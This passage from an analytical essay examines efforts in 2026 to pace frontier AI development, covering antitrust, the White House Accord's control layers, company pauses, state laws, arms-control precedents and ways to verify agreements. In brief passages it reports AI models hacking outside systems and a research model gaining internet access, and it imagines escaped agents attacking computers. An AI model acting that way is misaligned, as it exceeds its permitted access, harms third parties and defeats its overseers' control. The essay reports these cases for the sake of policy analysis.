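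The plaintiffs' case is hard to prove, because American courts do not infer an agreement merely from competitors acting alike, and the companies had named no speed, date or limit. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's decision not to wait as evidence of intent. But if a court accepted this reasoning, companies would have a reason to stop asking for permission in public, and losing that open discussion could make it harder for rivals to build trust.

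Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose giving the companies an antitrust waiver. They call the request a "ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, because companies could use it as cover for ordinary collusion. Federal agencies have opened an inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and he suggests that they explain when they would weigh a pause under the rule of reason. A law requiring developers to stop at specified capability levels would be a cleaner solution, since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, but in June he saw no sign that Congress was about to pass one.

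### The White House Accord and the November proposals

On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories represented Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets out the four layers of control that frontier companies should establish:

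1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the other three layers and receives their reports.

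The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. None of the layers limits how fast AI may improve or how capable it may become. An auditor could confirm that every control works as the company intended even if the controls are too weak for the model.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump's adviser David Sacks took it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". Because the accord is voluntary, it doesn't give the companies the antitrust protection that a legal mandate would, even though the president invited them to work together.

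Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the third layer and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements for auditors, but the question is fair. Auditors have a reason to be lenient when their income depends on the company they assess, and a company that can choose its auditor has a reason to pick a lenient one.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The first three would legally require what some companies already do voluntarily. The last two would restrict development itself, and would also solve the antitrust problem if the government set the limits.

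Later that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a series of thresholds that developers would cross only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. The first would depend on how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how a company would pass the check. The Rupture Brief adds that the proposal names no outside verifier or government overseer.

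The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | What companies would have to do | Who would check | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Train nothing beyond GPT-4 for six months | Nobody named | Criticism |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Admit evaluators, with no limit on speed | The evaluators | Damaging publicity |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Set up four layers of control, with no limit on speed | Outside auditors and a board committee | No legal penalty |
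| OpenAI's thresholds, November 2026 | Stop at thresholds, not yet chosen, until safeguards are adequate | Nobody named | Not specified |
| Amodei's principles, November 2026 | Obey legal limits, not yet written | Auditors and embedded evaluators | A legal penalty, if lawmakers set one |

The 2023 letter gave the clearest definition of slowing down, though nobody was ready to act on it. The 2026 proposals include better ways to check compliance but define slowing down more vaguely, so a company can support pacing and continue at full speed without breaking any promise.

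### What the companies gave up

Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. A company that doesn't intend to slow down can promise to do so as easily as one that does, so a step that requires it to spend money or lose time is better evidence that it would keep its promise.

OpenAI's pauses are the clearest examples. On 18 August, the company announced that it was slowing development. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of cyber capability defined in the company's own policy. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Axios described the measure as a two-week pause of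 some reinforcement learning. Astra was on sale by 11 September.

The second pause was stricter. From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, as OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes. Altman and Brockman later wrote that this came "at a real competitive cost". At the rate METR measured, time horizons grow by about 7% in 11 days, so if all progress at OpenAI had stopped, it would have fallen roughly that far behind a rival that kept going. The true loss was probably smaller, since other research could continue and chips not used for training could serve customers. OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan.

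Both pauses followed failures or warning signs at OpenAI, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. They show that a leading company will accept some delay when it is alarmed about its own models, but they provide little evidence about whether it would stay paused for months while a rival advanced.

OpenAI made other sacrifices, including the release it cancelled in September. When Pachocki published the loss of its models in November, he acknowledged in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". Altman also delayed OpenAI's sale of shares to the public until the company could "make confident safety decisions". The delay cost less than it might have because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

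The safety record behind these steps is mixed. Basu reports that on the day of the accord, the New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it called full safety cases "an aspirational north star", which is hard to hold a company to.

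Anthropic's main step against its own interests was to admit evaluators who can publish criticism. Amodei writes that the company has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It did not delay its share sale, which Karpf takes as a sign of how concerned Amodei really is. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 19 November, for about $81 billion.

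The sale makes a slowdown harder, because the company now has many more shareholders who paid for rapid growth and will lose money if growth slows. It doesn't prove that Amodei's fears are insincere, since a company that hopes to lead carefully also needs money.

Both companies also released new frontier models in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. This broke no promise, since pacing allows progress to continue and nobody had defined a speed. METR's November measurements show no sign of a slowdown, but they are weak evidence about the September statements because many of the models METR tested were already in development when the statements appeared. Measurements from 2027 will be more informative.

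Musk's words and conduct are harder to reconcile. According to the International Business Times, in November, two months after agreeing that AI should slow down, he admitted that his forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and predicted that Grok 5 would overtake it within two or three months. A company that is behind can catch up without advancing the frontier, but rivals that expect it to overtake them have less reason to slow down, whatever Musk said in September.

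### What existing law adds

American law provides some of the checks and penalties that the voluntary promises lack, but it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers, who may be the first to learn that a company is secretly breaking a promise. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers, a trade publication. Illinois has gone furthest on checking, with a law that requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to do so.

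These laws mainly help a company's rivals and the public find out what it is doing. Their penalties are small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company the law covers. That could persuade a company to file a report on time, but it would not deter one from training a model it expected to be worth billions of dollars.

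In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which developers share their advanced models with the federal government up to 30 days before release. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, called this an important step but said the government must be able "to block the release of systems" that pose an unacceptable risk to national security (CGTN (2026)).

The government soon did something similar without a new law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

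This power is a much stronger deterrent than a fine, because a company that can't sell its best model loses revenue every day. It also applies to all the American developers, so none has to worry that a rival will ignore it. But companies can't plan around rules they haven't seen, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. The June order also doesn't cover models a company uses only internally.

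### Objections to pacing by the companies

Some critics worry that the companies will write the rules to suit themselves, which political scientists call regulatory capture. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. The risk is real because the leading companies know the most about the technology and would gain from rules that keep newcomers out.

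The severity of the problem depends on whom a rule restricts. A licence that every small developer had to buy would protect the leaders, whereas a limit on the most capable models would restrict the leaders first. The leaders could still benefit from that limit if it kept rivals from overtaking them. A government could reduce this danger by setting the limit itself, exempting developers far below the frontier and giving outsiders access to the evidence.

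A related objection is that private companies should not set the pace of AI development for everyone, even if they choose it well. Karpf argues that we cannot rely on the AI industry to restrain itself, because its moral concerns conflict with its financial interests. Amodei replies that a slower pace would give society more time to deliberate about how to use AI. That extra time helps only if the public can act on what it decides, which it cannot do if the companies alone choose when to slow down and when to speed up again. The objection applies at least as much to racing, though, because companies that race also set the pace for everyone and leave less time to challenge it.

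Other people object that slowing down delays the benefits of AI, including cures that would save lives. Suppose that AI will eventually save 30 million lives a year, about half of all deaths, and that slowing down delays this by one year. Counting only the roughly 8 billion people alive today, the delay prevents more deaths than it causes if it lowers the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.4 percentage points. Hubinger, who puts that probability above 10%, would need only a small reduction to justify the delay. Someone who puts it at 0.1% should oppose the delay, because even removing the danger entirely would not make up for the lives lost.

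The calculation probably overstates the harm from pacing, because existing models would remain available for medical research. It also assumes that the extra time would make AI safer. If safety work made no progress in that year, or a careless rival took the lead, patients would have waited without any gain in safety.

Anthropic has long argued for a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts safer practices and its rivals copy them. Amodei says that when candidates join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Altman's promise to admit evaluators, made on the day Amodei published his plan, is a good example of one company following another.

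But Amodei admits that the strategy works better for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field. The strategy therefore gives a careful company a reason to race, even though Amodei insists that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI first. It also works only for practices that rivals gain by copying. Letting in evaluators may attract staff and customers, so competitors will want to do the same. But when a company slows down, its competitors gain most by not slowing down too, because they can take its customers and perhaps the lead.

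## Agreements between governments and how they could be checked

A government can protect its companies from one another by imposing the same limit on all of them, but nobody can impose a limit on governments. If Congress passed a law slowing American companies, Chinese companies could continue at full speed, and American companies could do the same if China passed such a law.

Governments have two advantages over companies. American and Chinese developers do nearly all frontier work, so an agreement could start with only two governments, and pairs coordinated much better than larger groups in the minimum effort experiments. Governments can also agree on limits without breaking competition law.

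### Why restraint is harder for states

A state that breaks a treaty has to worry mainly about how other states respond, whereas a company that breaks a contract can be taken before a judge whose orders the police enforce. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but the United States and China can each veto them.

States also care about relative gains, or how much they gain compared with a rival, because a stronger rival may later use its strength against them. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco put this into a formula. If a state receives *V* and its rival receives *W*, the state values the outcome at

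*V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

where *k* is how much it cares about the gap between them.

In the earlier stag hunt, joint restraint gave each side 4. A side that raced got 3, and a side that slowed down alone got 0. A state that races while its rival holds back is 3 points ahead, so it values that outcome at 3 + 3*k*. Joint restraint is still worth 4, because neither side is ahead. Once *k* is above 1/3, racing alone is worth more than joint restraint, and the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If two companies faced these payoffs and didn't care who was ahead, reassurance would be enough, but two rival states would need enforcement.

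Governments also struggle to agree on terms because each worries that the other will gain more. A freeze at present levels would preserve the American lead. Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

A state that arms only to protect itself can still start an arms race, because its neighbours feel threatened and arm too, which leaves everyone less secure. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Jervis later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones.

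AI for computer security fits the second condition well. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview, which could find more than 10,000 flaws in networks that people believed to be secure. According to *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Gordon Goldstein, 2026), the press was reporting by June that Anthropic engineers were working with the National Security Agency on offensive operations. The same model can find flaws to repair or to exploit, and an official in Beijing can't tell from outside which its owners intend.

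A large lead can provoke a rival. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) cites a warning that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent. The lead Americans regard as a safety margin could look to China "like a closing window".

The technology also has both civil and military uses, and the chips that run a customer-service chatbot can train a model to guide drones. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that arms control is hardest when military and civil versions of a technology look alike and the technology is spread throughout the economy. Both conditions apply to AI. Under them, inspectors have to see a great deal to be sure that nobody is cheating, and the inspected country has to expose many unrelated secrets.

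### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for controlling nuclear weapons to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of nuclear work. Officials and scientists had concluded in an earlier draft that inspectors alone could not keep national programmes peaceful, because bombs and power stations needed much of the same material and equipment. Under Baruch's version, no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs, but only once the controls were working.

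The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with bombs banned and existing ones destroyed before controls began. In July, during the talks, the United States tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Before Baruch spoke, Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build one, so a fairer offer might also have failed.

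In an AI agreement, the United States and China would have to settle who makes concessions first. The United States would want to keep its lead and its chip controls until inspections worked, while China would have to open its data centres to a rival that was still ahead. To avoid leaving either side badly exposed at any point, they could divide the exchange into small steps, for example with the United States relaxing its chip controls a little after each successful round of inspections.

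Some of today's proposals resemble the authority Baruch wanted to create. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends that a body with wider legitimacy than any coalition certify the most dangerous AI systems and restrict them where necessary. Wide support would help, but Baruch's plan had the votes of almost the whole commission and failed because one indispensable state did not agree.

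### The Biological Weapons Convention

Countries began signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, and it came into force in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspects a breach can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people behind a civilian front. In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

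Ken Alibek, another senior defector, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, but without inspections it could not prove this. An unverified ban can therefore fail even among states that would comply with a verified one.

The Soviet case suggests that whistleblowers might not expose a secret AI project in time. The Soviet programme had a very large staff, yet more than a decade passed before a senior insider exposed it. An AI project would need far fewer people and might need only a few months of secrecy. Countries negotiated for years over adding inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspections would expose American biodefence and commercial secrets without catching cheats. AI companies and intelligence agencies would probably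 make the same objection to AI inspections.

### The INF Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union did much better with the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspectors checked each side's declarations, watched the destruction and visited sites at short notice. Each country also kept inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants for 13 years, an arrangement similar to embedding evaluators in AI companies.

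The missiles were large and completely banned, so finding one was enough to prove a violation. A ban on training runs above a certain size would share this advantage, but a limit on the speed of AI development would require inspectors to measure how fast each side was advancing.

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of this kind. An AI agreement between two countries could likewise fail because one side detects a breach and has no good way to reverse it, or because a third country advances so far that one of the parties no longer wants to be bound.

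Anthropic wrote in its June essay on recursive self-improvement that such verification regimes took decades to build and that "We don't have that long" (quoted by Gordon Goldstein). The negotiations themselves took only six years, including a breakdown of more than a year, but they drew on satellites and earlier arms agreements that had taken much longer to develop. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the Cold War treaties.

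### What inspectors could see

A trained AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy onto a few disks, so inspectors have little hope of counting models. Chips are easier to count because TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a registry could record each one as it leaves the factory.

According to Gordon Goldstein, total AI computing capacity has grown by more than 300% a year since 2022, which means it has more than quadrupled each year. If this growth continued and every new chip were registered, unregistered chips would provide less than a quarter of all capacity after one year and less than a sixteenth after two. The registry would soon cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, even if nobody could find the older chips. If an agreement also slowed the production of new chips, the older ones would remain a large share of capacity for longer, which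 is a reason to start the registry before the slowdown.

Experience with the existing export controls is less encouraging. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that could show which country a chip was in. Because the software is optional, it won't stop smugglers, but a treaty could make something like it compulsory.

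Satellites can find the largest data centres, because a site that draws a gigawatt of power needs big buildings, heavy cooling and its own power lines or power plant. A smaller site is much harder to identify. The earlier example of a 10²⁶-operation run used 13,000 chips. If each chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, the site would draw 26 megawatts, which is as much as many factories and ordinary data centres use.

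Inspectors would also have to know what the registered chips were doing. Yonadav Shavit described one method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training. This fingerprint is a short code that changes if any part of the model changes but reveals nothing about the model. The developer would keep a full record of the training, which an inspector would use to rerun a few randomly chosen stretches and check that the results matched the fingerprints.

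Random checks can detect even a small violation. Suppose a company secretly uses 1% of its chips' time for a forbidden run. One check of a random chip at a random moment has a 1% chance of finding the run, but 300 independent checks have a 95% chance of finding it at least once, since 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.95. However many checks inspectors make on registered chips, they would still miss a run on chips they don't know about.

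| Method | What it could show | How a state might evade it | What exists now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | How many chips each country has, and where | Smuggling or a secret chip factory | Sales records and some location software |
| Satellites and electricity data | Large data centres | Smaller sites, or sites disguised as factories | Both already in use |
| Visits to data centres | Whether the declared chips are there | A second site that nobody declared | Methods from arms control, but no AI treaty to apply them |
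| Workload checks | What the chips computed | False records or unregistered chips | Designs, with much left to build and test |
| Intelligence and whistleblowers | Secret sites and research | Small teams and harsh punishment for informers | In use, but unpredictable |

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues conclude that states could eventually check large-scale AI development in six largely independent ways. One relies on security features inside AI chips, two on monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, through measures such as whistleblower programmes. They add that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of these technologies.

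Researchers would have to invent chip security that holds up when a government owns the chip and has months to attack it. They would also need a way to rerun a company's training without letting the inspector steal its methods. The hardest problem may be distinguishing between uses of a finished model. A company whose AI agents do research uses its chips in much the same way as one whose agents write code for customers. Inspectors enforcing a limit on recursive self-improvement would therefore have to know the purpose of the work as well as its size.

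A stricter limit can be easier to verify. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt dangerous advances while people keep access to today's safe applications. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100-class chips. Sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips from 2022, would need about five years to carry out 10²⁴ operations at 40% of their maximum speed, so an unmonitored group that small could not easily break the limit. However, inspectors would have to watch many universities and ordinary businesses.

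Scher and colleagues think their proposed agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that better AI methods could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist. The blog Continuations also favours a coarse but verifiable agreement, and would let countries far behind the frontier build additional gigawatt-scale data centres to serve their own people. A coarse limit prevents some harmless work, but it leaves less room for dispute over whether somebody has broken it.

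### When cheating does not pay

Verification doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. If *p* is the chance of detection, *F* is the cost of the penalty to the cheat, and *G* is the gain from cheating, a state that weighs only these will comply when

*p* × *F* > *G*

The same rule applies to rival companies, but a government can set the fine for its companies in advance. Between states, the penalty *F* is limited to what the other states are willing and able to do, such as imposing sanctions, cutting off chips or resuming the race themselves.

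Suppose a state would gain 10 points by cheating and lose 25 from the worst response by others. The chance of detection must then be above 40% to deter it. If monitors have a 5% chance of discovering a secret project in any month, they have a 26% chance of finding it within six months and a 46% chance within a year. That would deter a project that takes a year to pay off, but not one that takes six months. Adding an equally good, independent source of information would raise the six-month chance to 46%, which would deter the shorter project too.

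Inspectors may catch a violation too late, after the project has already succeeded. A state that gains a decisive lead may be able to ignore sanctions, so *F* shrinks as *G* grows. The International Atomic Energy Agency faces a similar problem and bases its inspection goals on how quickly a country could turn diverted material into a bomb. For plutonium that is ready to use, it aims to detect a diversion within a month. Inspectors of AI projects would likewise have to visit more often as training runs got shorter.

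False alarms are also a danger. If a state has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year, and monitors raise an alarm in 80% of the years when it cheats and 10% of the years when it doesn't, then over 1,000 years there would be 40 correct alarms and 95 false ones. Only about 30% of alarms would be real, so a rival that resumed racing at every alarm would usually be punishing a state that hadn't cheated. The INF inspectors' right to visit at short notice reduced this danger, because a suspicious country could check before it reacted.

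### American positions

President Trump's tone changed during the autumn of 2026, but he remained opposed to falling behind China. TechRadar reports that in mid-September he rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States was ahead and "I want to keep it that way", and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The second remark implies a very high *k* in Grieco's formula. On 14 September, he also called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press.

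On 4 October, five days after the White House Accord with the AI companies, President Trump announced a task force on AI called the Super Intelligence Force. By early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China, Reuters reported. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

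These statements are compatible with a narrow agreement in which the United States would give up little. They rule out a unilateral slowdown, but a mutual slowdown that preserved the American lead would not clearly contradict them. China is unlikely to accept a slowdown on those terms.

### The September summit

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the American side of a dialogue on AI planned for September. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, urged both delegations to share their concerns about losing control of AI and to start discussing pacing AI development explicitly. It expected no treaty but thought it would be foolish not to explore the opportunity.

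President Xi Jinping came to Washington later that month on a state visit that the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) calls historic. The two governments agreed on a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) says the summit produced few other breakthroughs and that Beijing did not immediately comment on the American account. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, by the White House's account, the two leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

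An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not slow AI development. If a swarm of American agents escaped during a test and attacked Chinese computers, for instance, Chinese officials who heard nothing from Washington might think the attack was deliberate. The channel could also help with false alarms under a later agreement, since a government could ask about a suspicious data centre before it retaliated. Each side would still decide what to report.

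### Chinese positions

The Chinese government called the September proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that confrontation and "malicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody. The reaction is easier to understand given that Amodei's essay both called for a slowdown and warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world".

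Chinese distrust extends to arms control precedents. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union took years after the Cuban missile crisis to start cooperating on nuclear weapons. The counterpart answered that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". The same objection could be raised when Americans cite the INF Treaty as a success, because the Soviet Union, the other party to it, no longer exists.

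In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, for which China offered Shanghai as a headquarters, and the Chinese government published an action plan for global AI governance. These proposals emphasise shared standards, a central role for the UN and access to AI for poorer countries, but would not limit how fast frontier AI advances. Gordon Goldstein thinks China has shown interest in safeguards largely to reduce the American advantage.

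Xi said in Washington that AI must develop under human control, and in November 2024 he and President Biden had agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) treats that modest accord as a starting point for further agreements. The promise was easy to make because neither government wanted to hand such a decision to a machine, but neither has any way to check that the other is keeping it.

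### The UN and the Paris Call

On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). Two months later, according to Al Jazeera, Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight. He cannot compel states to meet that goal. A year would be quick for diplomacy but slow compared with AI development, because at the pace METR measured, time horizons would grow about tenfold in that time.

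France also led a smaller effort outside the UN. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

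The fastest developer sets the frontier, so the frontier could keep advancing even if the Paris Call's signers made strict promises. The call could still be useful if its signers developed tests and reporting methods that the absent parties later adopted. But Weber's experiment suggests starting with the most important parties, and the Paris Call has started without the two most important governments.

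### Amodei's ladder

Amodei wants governments to start by banning narrow, obviously dangerous uses of AI and work up to limiting the speed of AI development. At the Security Council, he proposed starting with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He has also praised the incident channel. He wants democracies to share safety standards, which the third agreement in the table would extend to China.

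| Agreement | What each side would give up | What each would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| No use of AI to make biological weapons | Little that it admits to wanting | Whether models refuse dangerous requests, and whether secret laboratories use AI |
| Reports of serious incidents | Some secrecy and prestige | Whether the other side is staying silent |
| Common safety standards and tests | Time before each new model | Test results, and whether untested models exist |
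| A speed limit on frontier AI | Part of the lead it hopes to gain | Chips, workloads and research |

The first agreement seems to add little to the Biological Weapons Convention, which already bans the weapons, unless it also obliges states to make their companies' models refuse to help build them. An outside tester can check a released model for this by asking it for such help, but nobody could easily check a promise about secret military laboratories.

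Starting with easy agreements lets officials get to know one another and practise inspections when little is at stake. But success with these is only weak evidence that states will accept the hardest ones, because a state can keep promises that require no sacrifice and still refuse one that would make it give up a lead. Moving from easy agreements to harder ones also takes time, and Amodei told the Security Council that AI might reach what he calls "a country of geniuses in a data center" within one or two years, or sooner.

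He has made the highest step harder by insisting that the United States not loosen its export controls, because access to chips is probably what China would most like in return for inspections. Simon Goldstein and Salib suggest pressure instead, arguing that the United States must be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. A threat could get China to negotiate, but it would also support the view in Beijing that pacing is a way to contain China.

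Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, objects that the head of a technology company should not be making foreign policy, especially in terms that inflame relations with China, the country whose help matters most. Shultz also says that Amodei implies, without evidence, that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. If Chinese officials do fear a loss of control, the two countries may be in a stag hunt, and the higher steps of the ladder are less remote than Amodei suggests.

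### Whether an agreement would favour the cheat

Opponents of a treaty argue that honest states would slow down while a dishonest one quietly took the lead. Anthropic favours creating the option of a pause, but its June essay says that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead. In January, Amodei went further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), predicting that if the democracies stopped, "authoritarian countries would simply keep going", since nothing could enforce an agreement.

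A secret American AI project is likely to leak through journalists, courts or disgruntled employees, while a Chinese engineer who told foreigners about a secret Chinese project would risk prosecution for espionage. If both countries signed a treaty with weak inspections, it would therefore constrain the United States more than China. The United States would have good reason to insist on stronger inspections than it needs to prove its own compliance.

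But hiding slows a cheat down, because a secret project can't use the country's known data centres, recruit openly or earn money from customers. Without a treaty, the same state could use all its chips and researchers openly. A weak treaty may still be worse for an honest party than no treaty if that party slows down a great deal and the cheat hardly at all. How much the honest party should slow down therefore depends on how large a secret project its inspectors could miss.

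Another reply is that the United States has room to slow down even without Chinese cooperation. *America First* points out that people who warn that China will overtake the United States sometimes also say that Chinese progress depends on American models. It asks whether the United States, if it is the only country able to produce frontier models, could control the pace of their development alone. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because they would have less capable models to learn from. It proposes starting with American regulation and extending it to other countries later.

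Bauschard questions how much a rival would gain by leading. A country can have the best model and still lack the factories, energy and trained people to turn it into military power. A country that cheated successfully might then gain little more than a few months at the top of the rankings, which would make *G* small and deterrence easy. This is reassuring about modest leads in ordinary models, but much less so if recursive self-improvement lets a small lead grow quickly.

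Amodei's position depends on China more than his emphasis on the American lead suggests. He thinks democracies can safely slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Epoch AI puts that lead at seven months on average, but Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. Unless unreleased models and chip controls make the real lead much longer, the United States can't gain that time by itself, and an agreement with China becomes the step he most needs.
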